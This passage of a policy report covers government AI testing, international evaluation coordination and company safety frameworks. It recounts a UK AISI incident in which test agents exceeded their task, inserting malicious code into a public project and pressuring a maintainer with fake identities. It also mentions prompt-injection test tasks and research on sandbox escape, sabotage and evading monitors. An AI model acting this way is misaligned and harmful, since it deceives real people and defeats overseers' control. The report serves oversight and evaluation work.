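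Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

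Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. We shouldn't expect these rates elsewhere, because in some runs the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could only succeed by going beyond the task, and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. No one had instructed the agents either to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so.

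The institute can't yet say when the agents understood that the people were real. The timing greatly affects what the incident reveals about the models' values, though the maintainer faced the same malicious code either way.

This incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' new models. Some commentators wondered whether the recent incidents were, Pinsent Masons reported, but GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its rules, and it helped remove what they had left behind. The report also embarrasses the institute, which admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

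Anthropic has described four comparable incidents in its own cyber tests. A single outside partner had built all of those tests, and Anthropic says that a misconfiguration connected its models to the internet, although they had been told they had no access. Checking the connection could have prevented those incidents, but it wouldn't have helped the institute, whose connection worked as intended.

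This accident meets the standard for a first identification better than most of the planned tests do, because there is a dated security alert, a full record of the runs, and confirmation from an outside company. OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported agents hacking other organisations, but UK AISI said it had never seen agents try to manipulate real people in this way. Unless one of the developers had seen it privately, the institute was the first to find this behaviour, although it wasn't looking for it.

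The institute's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes:

- Testers will control internet access more tightly, and will have to justify it each time instead of allowing it by default.
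- Monitoring will follow each test as it runs, so that it can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Test designs will assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, with extra checks that the task is solvable by the intended route.

On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that all three changes were in place and most testing could resume. The National Cyber Security Centre had helped with the work, which AISI called a first phase. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

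An agent with internet access and no cyber filters is a risk to the public even during a test, so a government body has to include its own tests in its list of hazards. But if tighter controls stop the agent from downloading the tools a real attacker would use, it may do worse, and testers may then underestimate what it could do if misused.

The AI Security Institute has since based a test on the accident. In late September, it used simulations to see whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attempt similar attacks on software projects without permission. The institute reported that the model did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. No real maintainer was at risk this time, but the testers now have to ask whether the model would have done the same if it had believed the project was real.

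## How do governments coordinate with each other?

Every government that tests AI agents will encounter models that may detect that they are being tested, so governments have good reason to compare methods. Their main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US evaluation body founded the network in November 2024, and the UK became its coordinator in December 2025.

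The Network works more like a scientific society than a regulator. Members meet alongside large AI conferences, run tests together and write guidance. As coordinator, the UK helps shape this work and leads the drafting, but it can't order another member to run a test or accept a result.

### Six aspects of risk assessment

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (20 November 2024) describes six aspects of a good risk assessment.

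| Aspect | What an evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| Actionable | Tie results to decisions about safeguards, for example by comparing them with a threshold |
| Transparent | Publish methods and results, as far as safety, privacy and commercial secrecy allow |
| Comprehensive | Use several methods, and connect the results to harm that real users or society could suffer |
| Multistakeholder | Involve companies, academics, civil society and people the harm might affect |
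| Iterative | Repeat the assessment during development and after release, using what monitoring finds |
| Reproducible | Keep records good enough for an outside evaluator to repeat the work |

The first aspect would probably make the most practical difference. Suppose testers find that the new coding model can break into a water company's network from outside and reach the pump controls in one attempt out of eight. If nobody decided beforehand what that result would mean, the model's developer can argue afterwards that one in eight is tolerable.

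Transparency and reproducibility are harder to achieve for national-security tests because outsiders cannot repeat classified tests. The members therefore asked for both only as far as possible. They also agreed that each member would "retain flexibility" over its own assessments, so the statement is not binding.

Members said that evaluators may prioritize some areas of risk according to how severe or likely the harm is, or how well society could cope with it. The statement does not list hazards, so two governments could follow all six aspects carefully and still look for different hazards.

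### Testing AI agents together

The members have published three joint exercises. The US, the UK and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025 the Network tested models in several languages and on cybersecurity, and in July 2025 it published an exercise on AI agents, in which the US took no part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published exercise since then.

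*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of the agent exercise. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the tests on cyber skills. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a third lead.

For fraud and leaks, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The report identifies the models only by letters. One was a larger closed model, and the other was a smaller model with open weights. All the tools were simulated, so an agent could "send" money without moving any. There were three types of task:

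- In some, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport.
- In others, the request was harmless, but the agent came across a hidden instruction, for instance to send the user's private data to a stranger.
- The rest were harmless requests that a careless agent could handle badly, such as posting a file of tweets when one of them contained a password.

The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, models passed up to 99% of the tasks in some categories. The models and tasks differed between the two exercises, so the lower pass rates are only a rough sign that models are less safe as agents.

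The pass rates also count harmless failures together with harmful ones. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request and, in some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The 54% of tasks that the larger model failed therefore include some in which it did no harm, and finding out how often it did harm would require separate figures for each type of task.

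Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and people at the institutes checked the grades. The grading models disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language. The models were usually more lenient, so relying on them would tend to make agents look safer than they are. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the grading models classed the request as harmless.

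The graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India isn't a member of the Network, and although Kenya is, Adan and colleagues found that it had little control over how the testing worked. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, while Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model in any of the three exercises. A lack of money can't fully explain this, because Canada is rich. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

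Kenya's tasks show what a wider membership can add, because they brought fraud risks that matter in Kenya into a test designed elsewhere. But someone has to rerun the tasks on each new model to see whether those risks have grown, and nothing in the public record shows that Kenya could do so without another institute's help.

### What changed when institutes varied the test

For the cyber strand, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia used two open models and two public sets of security challenges. They first ran a common baseline to make sure their setups matched, then each changed different settings. South Korea and France tried variations on the fraud and leakage tests.

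| What changed | Who changed it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of the model's output ("temperature"), in fraud and leakage | South Korea | No significant difference |
| Size of the model, in fraud and leakage | South Korea | Larger models usually passed more often, with one exception |
| Instructions to the grading model | France | A trial of simpler grading that also recorded whether tools had failed |
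| Temperature, in cyber | UK, EU and Australia | One model did worse at high settings, the other barely changed |
| Twice as much text to work with per attempt | UK, EU and Australia | Almost no gain |
| Different prompts, or one tool fewer | UK, EU and Australia | No significant effect |
| A harder set of challenges | UK, EU and Australia | By far the largest effect |

Most of the settings mattered less than the institutes had expected. The choice of challenges mattered most, partly because one set was much harder than the other. Both sets tested the same broad skill, so the choice between testing for cyberattacks and manipulation should matter even more. Two institutes could agree on every setting in the table and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous because they had chosen different tests.

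Luck also affected the results. Each model made ten attempts at each challenge. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 challenges on some attempts but not on others. If two institutes had each allowed a single attempt, one could have reported that the model had a skill and the other that it didn't, even with identical instructions. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which could help institutes decide how many attempts to pay for.

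The human reviewers disagreed too. They weren't sure, for example, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. This is a disagreement about what counts as harm, and better measurement won't settle it. Some reviewers also passed or failed every case, while others more readily marked unclear cases as impossible to judge. Seah and colleagues recommend that testers agree on how to handle ambiguous tasks before they start.

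### From San Diego to Seoul

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 to work out what they agreed on. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus. Evaluators should:

- decide what they are testing for before they start;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose between testing a model at its best and testing it in ordinary use;
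- check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow;
- give the uncertainty in the results and make the tests realistic;
- consider other languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of these. The members also listed five questions they hadn't settled. By the time they met again in Seoul in July 2026, they had finished their first guidance document, and three institutes had each written a paper on one of the questions, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

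| Open after San Diego | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations use risk models, which explain how an ability could lead to harm? | No paper |
| What should evaluators do first when money and time are short? | French paper: start from the decision that the test will inform, and begin with light tests |
| What should they share? | Canadian paper: almost everything, except details such as weapons datasets or ways past safeguards |
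| How flexible should report templates be? | No paper |
| How should they test whole systems, and not just models? | Singaporean paper: build realistic conditions, and score how a system reached its result as well as the result |

Each of the three papers gives one institute's view, so the questions are still open for the Network as a whole. The first question matters most for identifying risks, because a risk model in this sense is much the same as a threat model, which UK AISI staff consider essential. Attendees in San Diego pointed out that some evaluations, such as running a public benchmark, don't measure risk at all. Members can therefore agree on how to run such a test without discussing how the model might harm people.

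*Best Practice* (2026), the guidance document from the Network (NAAIMES), is for outside evaluators who want to run existing tests that a computer can score. It doesn't cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how models tend to behave, or trials of how much a model helps people. It also leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results.

Within those limits it gives practical advice, such as keeping the questions used to adjust a test separate from those used for the final score. Suppose a model gets half the answers right on average, whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions. By luck alone, the best prompt will typically score about 59%. If the evaluator reports that score, the model will look better than it is.

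Scoring a model on fresh questions removes this error but gives a less precise result. NAAIMES suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final score. If that leaves 25 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%. The guidance presents the 20–30% figure as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a small test might do better to find more questions than to split the ones it has.

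*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), which the Australian government published on 24 July, also suggests cutting off internet access where a test doesn't need it, so that models can't look up the answers. UK AISI's July incident, in which agents misused their internet access, began the next day. The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, which the members will address next.

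### Do the members agree on which hazards to look for?

Governments mostly don't coordinate with each other on identifying risks, and the Network hasn't tried very hard to change that. Its joint exercises covered cyber capabilities, fraud and leaks, which are fairly uncontroversial. Members' national lists of risks still differ, as described earlier, on matters such as bias and manipulation.

Members dropped the word "safety" from the Network's name in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a shift in priorities towards a science of measurement that can keep pace with AI. The US, by contrast, wants the Network's technical work to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation,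 and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

The main objection to the change is that measurement is only part of an institute's job. An institute can measure how well a model writes code without asking whether anybody could use the model to shut off a city's water. The Network's documents give this objection some support. In 2024 the members wanted assessments to lead to safeguards and to connect with real harm. Their 2026 guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, and one of its examples is a company choosing software to screen job applicants.

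The narrower subject is defensible because governments that disagree about politics can still agree on how many attempts a model should get in a test, which makes their results easier to compare. It may also have helped to keep the US involved. The US did not take part in the 2025 agent exercise, but it hosted the San Diego meeting where members confirmed the new name. Some of the guidance also deals with problems that matter when testing for any dangerous ability, such as models that cheat or recognise that they are being tested.

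UK AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3's cyber skills without the rest of the Network and published results within a week of the model's release. They named the model, which the reports of the agent exercise did not do, so defenders could act on the findings. Ten members would have struggled to work that fast, and some might not have been willing to share what they knew about attackers.

### The autumn 2026 access dispute

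Two months later, the same two governments disagreed over who should see new models first. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

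Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. The company said that only a set of US organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to give partners abroad access as quickly as possible. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

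A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. If a new model is good at finding flaws in software, the software's owners would want to fix them before anyone else tries the model. The official also said that the US should go first "because they're American companies", and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model.

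There was also a political side. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that Donald Trump had said "globalist" organisations shouldn't interfere in the development of American models, and that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was trying to make the UK a world leader in regulating AI. An administration opposed to regulation might well hesitate to help with that, although UK AISI tests models and doesn't regulate them.

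Henry de Zoete, the director of the British institute, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, yet it has built much of its work around seeing models early. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute can no longer assume it will get early access, and want it to do more work that doesn't depend on that access, such as helping British testing companies.

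On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately comment to Reuters, so the reason for the reversal isn't clear. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the British government was meanwhile preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation.

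Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic was already withholding Mythos 5.1 when the first report came out.

Even a short delay can ruin a test. If a company plans to release a model in four weeks and the US review takes three, the British testers have one week left, which is barely enough for their quickest automated tests and far too little for a team of experts. Testing one after the other also makes it more likely that a flaw only the British would have noticed reaches customers. If the US is worried about its own systems, it could let both governments test at the same time and restrict what the British staff may do with the model.

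The Network, which the US founded and the UK coordinates, did not help the UK here because its members have never promised one another access to models.

### China

China isn't a member of the Network, although Chinese companies make several of the most capable open models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) is one source on the hazards that Chinese researchers worry about. It was written for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Qiao and Zeng, who work at Chinese institutions, led the report with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works at Cambridge, and staff from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei contributed. The report doesn't represent the Chinese government's position and leaves out military uses.

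Qiao and colleagues sort risks by the kind of harm they cause.

| Area | Example | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Fraudsters imitate a senior official's voice | Already causing harm |
| Information integrity | A fake video shows a candidate withdrawing from an election | Already causing harm |
| Critical systems | AI fails in infrastructure or a public service | Already causing harm |
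| Social cognition and structure | Gradual effects on jobs and education | Building up slowly |
| Catastrophic and existential | People lose control of a highly autonomous system | Possibly extreme, but poorly understood |

For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend testing for dangerous abilities before release, setting capability thresholds in advance, and keeping a way to shut the system down. A European evaluator would recognise most of this. All four risks that companies must consider under the EU's Code of Practice fit somewhere in the table. As written, the Chinese list looks closer to the European list than the American list does.

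Sorting by harm may not show testers which ability to measure, because the same ability might be involved in several categories of harm. If someone used the coding model to shut off a city's water, that would count as both misuse and a failure of a critical system. If the model did it on its own, it could belong in the last row too. Qiao and colleagues accept that one incident often falls into several areas.

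The Chinese authorities use another classification. Their AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, divides risks into those from the technology itself, those from how people use it, and wider effects on society. It covers AI agents separately. Comparing findings between governments would require mapping these categories onto the European and American ones, and Qiao and colleagues call for this kind of mapping. They also want countries to coordinate their safety tests so that results are comparable, which is close to what the Network is trying to do without China.

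After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the US announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, had reported that Trump and Xi agreed on the term "super intelligence".

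The terms are limited to an exchange of views and a communication line for incidents. They don't include joint testing or define an incident. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

A channel for governments to tell each other about AI incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Investigators in Beijing would see an attack from an American address and might reasonably blame the US government. A quick message from US officials could explain what had happened and help the hospital stop the agent. Chinese officials would be more likely to believe the message if they had already dealt with the same US officials over smaller problems.

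The channel would be less useful for revealing new hazards, because an incident has to happen before anyone uses it. The two governments could also use it to share near misses if their own companies reported them, but most countries would need new arrangements for such reporting. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they studied had a reasonably stable system for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

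## How does government guidance relate to company practice and standards?

Companies began writing frontier safety frameworks before any government had a body to test for severe AI risks. In these frameworks, a company states which severe risks it tracks and what it will do at each capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first ones to September 2023, two months before the UK founded its AI Safety Institute. Governments later turned the practice into a shared commitment, and public bodies now both borrow from the frameworks and try to correct them.

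### From company policy to shared promise

The idea of safety policies for frontier AI came partly from outside the companies. In late 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. METR published a primer on such policies in the same period, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The UK government also requested safety policies at about that time, before the Bletchley summit.

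At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. The companies chose the risks and the thresholds themselves, though the commitments encouraged them to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments.

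The commitments carried no penalty for companies that failed to meet them. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, so eight of the twenty signatories had not published one after a year and a half.

Public bodies then began to influence the content of the frameworks. In September 2024, AISI called for submissions to an invitation-only conference where companies and researchers would work on designing frameworks. It had also begun to promote safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. A company might promise in its framework to add safeguards if a model can attack infrastructure. In a safety case for the new coding model, it would have to show with test results either that the model can't do this or that the safeguards stop it. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a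 model lacks offensive cyber skills.

Lawmakers have in turn borrowed from the companies, and frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily are now a legal requirement in some places. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have to give the AI Office a framework, and a Californian law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish one. Companies now write their policies partly to meet these requirements. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover both. OpenAI says that emerging standards also informed its approach, including ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI.

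### How companies choose which risks to track

The Frontier Model Forum's report, published in June 2025, describes how its members decide what belongs in a framework. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all of them had one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks are most useful for risks with four features:

- **Marginal risk.** The model makes the harm easier than existing tools, such as search engines, already do.
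- **Severity and scale.** The harm could be severe for many people or cause tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Credibility.** There is a believable pathway to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely.
- **Speed and irreversibility.** The harm could happen at once or be impossible to undo, which leaves the developer little time to react.

The forum found an emerging consensus on three groups of hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour. The last group includes systems that act against human intentions and systems that improve themselves faster than people can manage. Every member's framework covered at least two of the three groups.

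The table applies the four criteria to six hazards. The first three are on the forum's list, and the judgments about the others are only illustrative.

| Hazard | Does the model add risk? | Catastrophic scale? | Credible pathway? | Sudden or irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with building a biological weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
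| An autonomous system working against its operators | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without precedent | Yes |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Yes | Possibly, in total | Yes | Mostly no |
| Biased screening of job applicants | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes | Mostly no |
| Repeating dangerous facts that are easy to find online | No | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

If AI-assisted fraud cost ten million people $2,000 each in one year, the $20 billion total would fit the forum's idea of large-scale damage. But the fraud would probably fail the fourth criterion, because the losses would build up over months while banks and police could see them growing and respond. Harmful manipulation, which companies must consider under the European Code, is not among the forum's three groups either.

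To find hazards that meet the criteria, analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crisis, and ask how a model might help cause it. They can also start from what a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both, with help from forecasts, expert surveys, workshops and exercises in which people act out a crisis. The American government's draft guidance on misuse describes a similar process but doesn't require a harm to be catastrophic before anyone investigates it.

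Once a hazard is on the list, a company typically sets two thresholds. The first determines when the company must add safeguards. In the pump example, this might be when the model reaches the control network in one attempt out of ten (an invented figure). The second sets how well those safeguards must work before the company may release the model or train it further.

Companies disagree about what to compare the remaining risk with. A fixed historical baseline is consistent, but a careful company using it could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. A baseline that moves with the rest of the industry avoids this problem but allows what the forum calls "risk creep", a slow build-up of risk across releases, as in the pump example. The forum treats the choice as an open question and suggests that companies might benefit from settling it together.

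### How the published frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. It gave a reason for each grade, with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement. Most of the work took place at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. The criteria came from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025), which adapted methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

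Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The right-hand column below shows what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
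| Governance, meaning who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another. Copying would help less with identifying risks, because even combining the best ideas from all twelve frameworks would earn less than half the marks. To improve further, companies would have to adopt methods from outside the industry or invent their own.

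The study divided risk identification into three parts: classifying known risks, searching for unknown ones, and working out how each could lead to harm. Most companies scored close to zero on the search for unknown risks. Their frameworks focus on fixed categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and don't describe a process for finding other risks.

The Frontier Model Forum gives a more favourable account, saying that some developers do look for emerging risks by studying how people use released models and by consulting experts in fields not yet on the list. Both accounts could be true, since a company can do this work without promising it in public. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded documents, which may differ from what companies do, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could therefore raise its score by making promises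 it later breaks, and one that searches very well for new hazards in private could score zero.

The scoring is also somewhat circular, because Siméon Campos helped write both the criteria and the study that applied them. A low score partly shows that a company disagrees with SaferAI about what good risk management looks like. The finding on unknown risks is more reliable than the overall percentages, because it depends mostly on whether a framework describes a process for identifying such risks, and anyone can check the published quotations. It is also consistent with Mylius, who found no systematic method in the frameworks for identifying hazards.

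### Is a short list of severe risks enough?

Companies have a good reason to keep the list of risks in their frameworks short. A framework may commit a company to withholding a model or stopping work on it, which makes sense for a model that could cause a pandemic, but not for a fault that engineers can quickly correct. The Frontier Model Forum compares this with nuclear energy and finance, where organisations also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. Many developers have other policies for less extreme harms.

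The forum also argues that countries can agree more easily on severe risks, while culture affects how people see many of the others. Governments' risk lists support this, since they differ mainly on bias and manipulation.

The weak point in the companies' approach is the requirement that a hazard have a credible pathway to harm. The forum admits that developers have little evidence about how extreme harms might happen, and wants them to avoid becoming "overly speculative". That is sensible for choosing thresholds. But a hazard that nobody has studied will rarely have a known credible pathway, and a company that requires one before studying the hazard may never find that pathway. For example, an agent quietly weakening its own monitoring might have sounded speculative a few years ago.

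Critics also object that companies decide for themselves what counts as too much risk. A company can estimate how often its model might help someone attack a water supply, but it has no special authority to decide how often is tolerable. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of defined harms and thresholds first among ten gaps in the UK's approach. They think the government should decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for the decision.

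Companies can also change their own rules. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses each of the three leading developers of retreating from or working around its safety commitments, with no outside standard to prevent this. ARI campaigns for binding rules, so it has reason to put this strongly. Stelling and colleagues concluded more mildly that some commitments seemed to have weakened without a clear justification, though outsiders often can't tell whether a revision is sensible.

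A change log would help with this if, whenever a company removed a risk from its framework, it recorded which of the four criteria the risk no longer met and on what evidence. If it stopped tracking persuasion, for instance, readers could see whether its tests had found little effect or it had decided that the harm was not large enough. The company could still keep a short list for decisions about pausing, and have a separate team look for hazards that don't yet meet the criteria.

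### Hazards that arise during development

The early frameworks mostly addressed what would happen after release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" threshold needed safeguards before deployment. A model at the higher "Critical" threshold also needed them during development, even if OpenAI had no plan to release it.

That division looks less safe now that companies use their best models internally and let them act as agents during training. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. In August 2026, OpenAI paused a major training run over cyber risks and said it would update its framework to combine its safeguards for training and deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold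 over cyber risks*.

On 22 September, the British prime minister committed to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Britain's AISI responded on 12 October with a paper on development practices. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that progress in AI had outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself".

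AISI's research earlier in 2026 shows more concretely what can go wrong at this stage. In March, AISI introduced a test of whether agents can break out of the isolated environments they run in. In April it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and in July it described attempts to get past the monitors companies use to watch their own models. An agent could do any of these things before any customer had used it. The July hacking incidents and AISI's own accident also happened during testing.

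In its October paper, AISI asks developers and others to work with it on the technical practices and controls that it considers most urgent. It hopes the results can later inform formal standards. AISI says that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and it has no power to do so. The advantage of this approach is that engineers can try out a practice within weeks and drop it if it doesn't work, whereas a legal requirement written too early might tie companies to a poor method.

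Two weeks before AISI's paper, OpenAI published its own guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. A model practising hacking or office work this way may run programs thousands of times a day, so it can do damage during training.

OpenAI believes that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a company continues any such run on a frontier model. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because models behave in ways that are hard to predict at each new level of ability.

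The Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes what the documentation should cover: how the training avoids teaching bad behaviour, how the company isolates the model, and how it monitors what the model does. Several of the practices also help with identifying risks:

- Staff use AI agents to look for flawed training tasks, where a model could get a high score by cheating.
- They check whether the model has noticed that it is in a test and changed its behaviour.
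- Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report, looks for holes in the argument, and gives a separate view of the risk. The training team has to reply.
- The company keeps records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trace what happened.
- If someone discovers a problem that may undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

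The dissenting report is the most interesting of these. Suppose the coding company's safety case depends on the claim that its model can't reach the internet during training. The dissenter might point out that the model can download software packages through an internal server that is connected to the internet. The training team would then have to close the connection or explain why it is safe. Without the report, a junior engineer who had noticed the connection might hesitate to delay an expensive run.

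A safety case covers only the hazards on its list, and this practice assigns a dissenter to find any that are missing. However, the dissenter works for the company and may share its assumptions. OpenAI's guidelines also call for auditors to have enough access to check the safety case, and for the company to publish its findings after investigating a serious incident. Other developers could then add the hazard to their own lists.

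AISI and OpenAI both think that severe risks can arise before release, that current practice hasn't kept up, and that developers should work out better methods now and make them more formal later. AISI wants the work to inform technical standards, and OpenAI is writing a framework to codify its practices. Both are also interested in safety cases, which AISI has studied since 2024. Engineers in other industries have used safety cases for decades, so this shared interest doesn't prove that AISI persuaded OpenAI.

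OpenAI has used stronger language about obligation than the public body has. It says documentation should be required, and in September its head of global affairs asked for mandatory national safety rules (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The guidelines are not such rules, and OpenAI is still introducing them internally and expects to revise them.

Overlapping paperwork could become a problem as more bodies ask companies for documentation. California, New York and the EU all have rules that cover risks from companies' internal use of their models, and IAPS, a think tank, has proposed a single report format that would satisfy all three. A shared format would save lawyers' time and make it easier to notice when one company has considered a hazard that another hasn't.

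### How a voluntary standard is made

Standards committees can turn practices like these into a common method that companies, customers and regulators can all refer to. The procedure in the United States is roughly as follows:

1. Someone proposes a project and describes its scope. If the standards body accepts the proposal, it announces the project so that other people can join or object.
2. A committee writes a draft. Its members usually come from companies, government, universities and other organisations with an interest in the subject.
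3. The members vote. Anyone who votes against the draft is expected to explain why, and the public can comment. The committee has to consider the objections and respond to them, and it may revise the draft and vote again.
4. Once there is consensus, and after any appeals, the standards body publishes the text. It reviews the standard every few years.

Consensus here means substantial agreement, which is more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, so one developer can't block a standard because it dislikes a paragraph. But a committee that wants broad support may replace a demanding rule, such as "search for unknown risks every three months", with a vaguer one, such as "consider emerging risks as appropriate".

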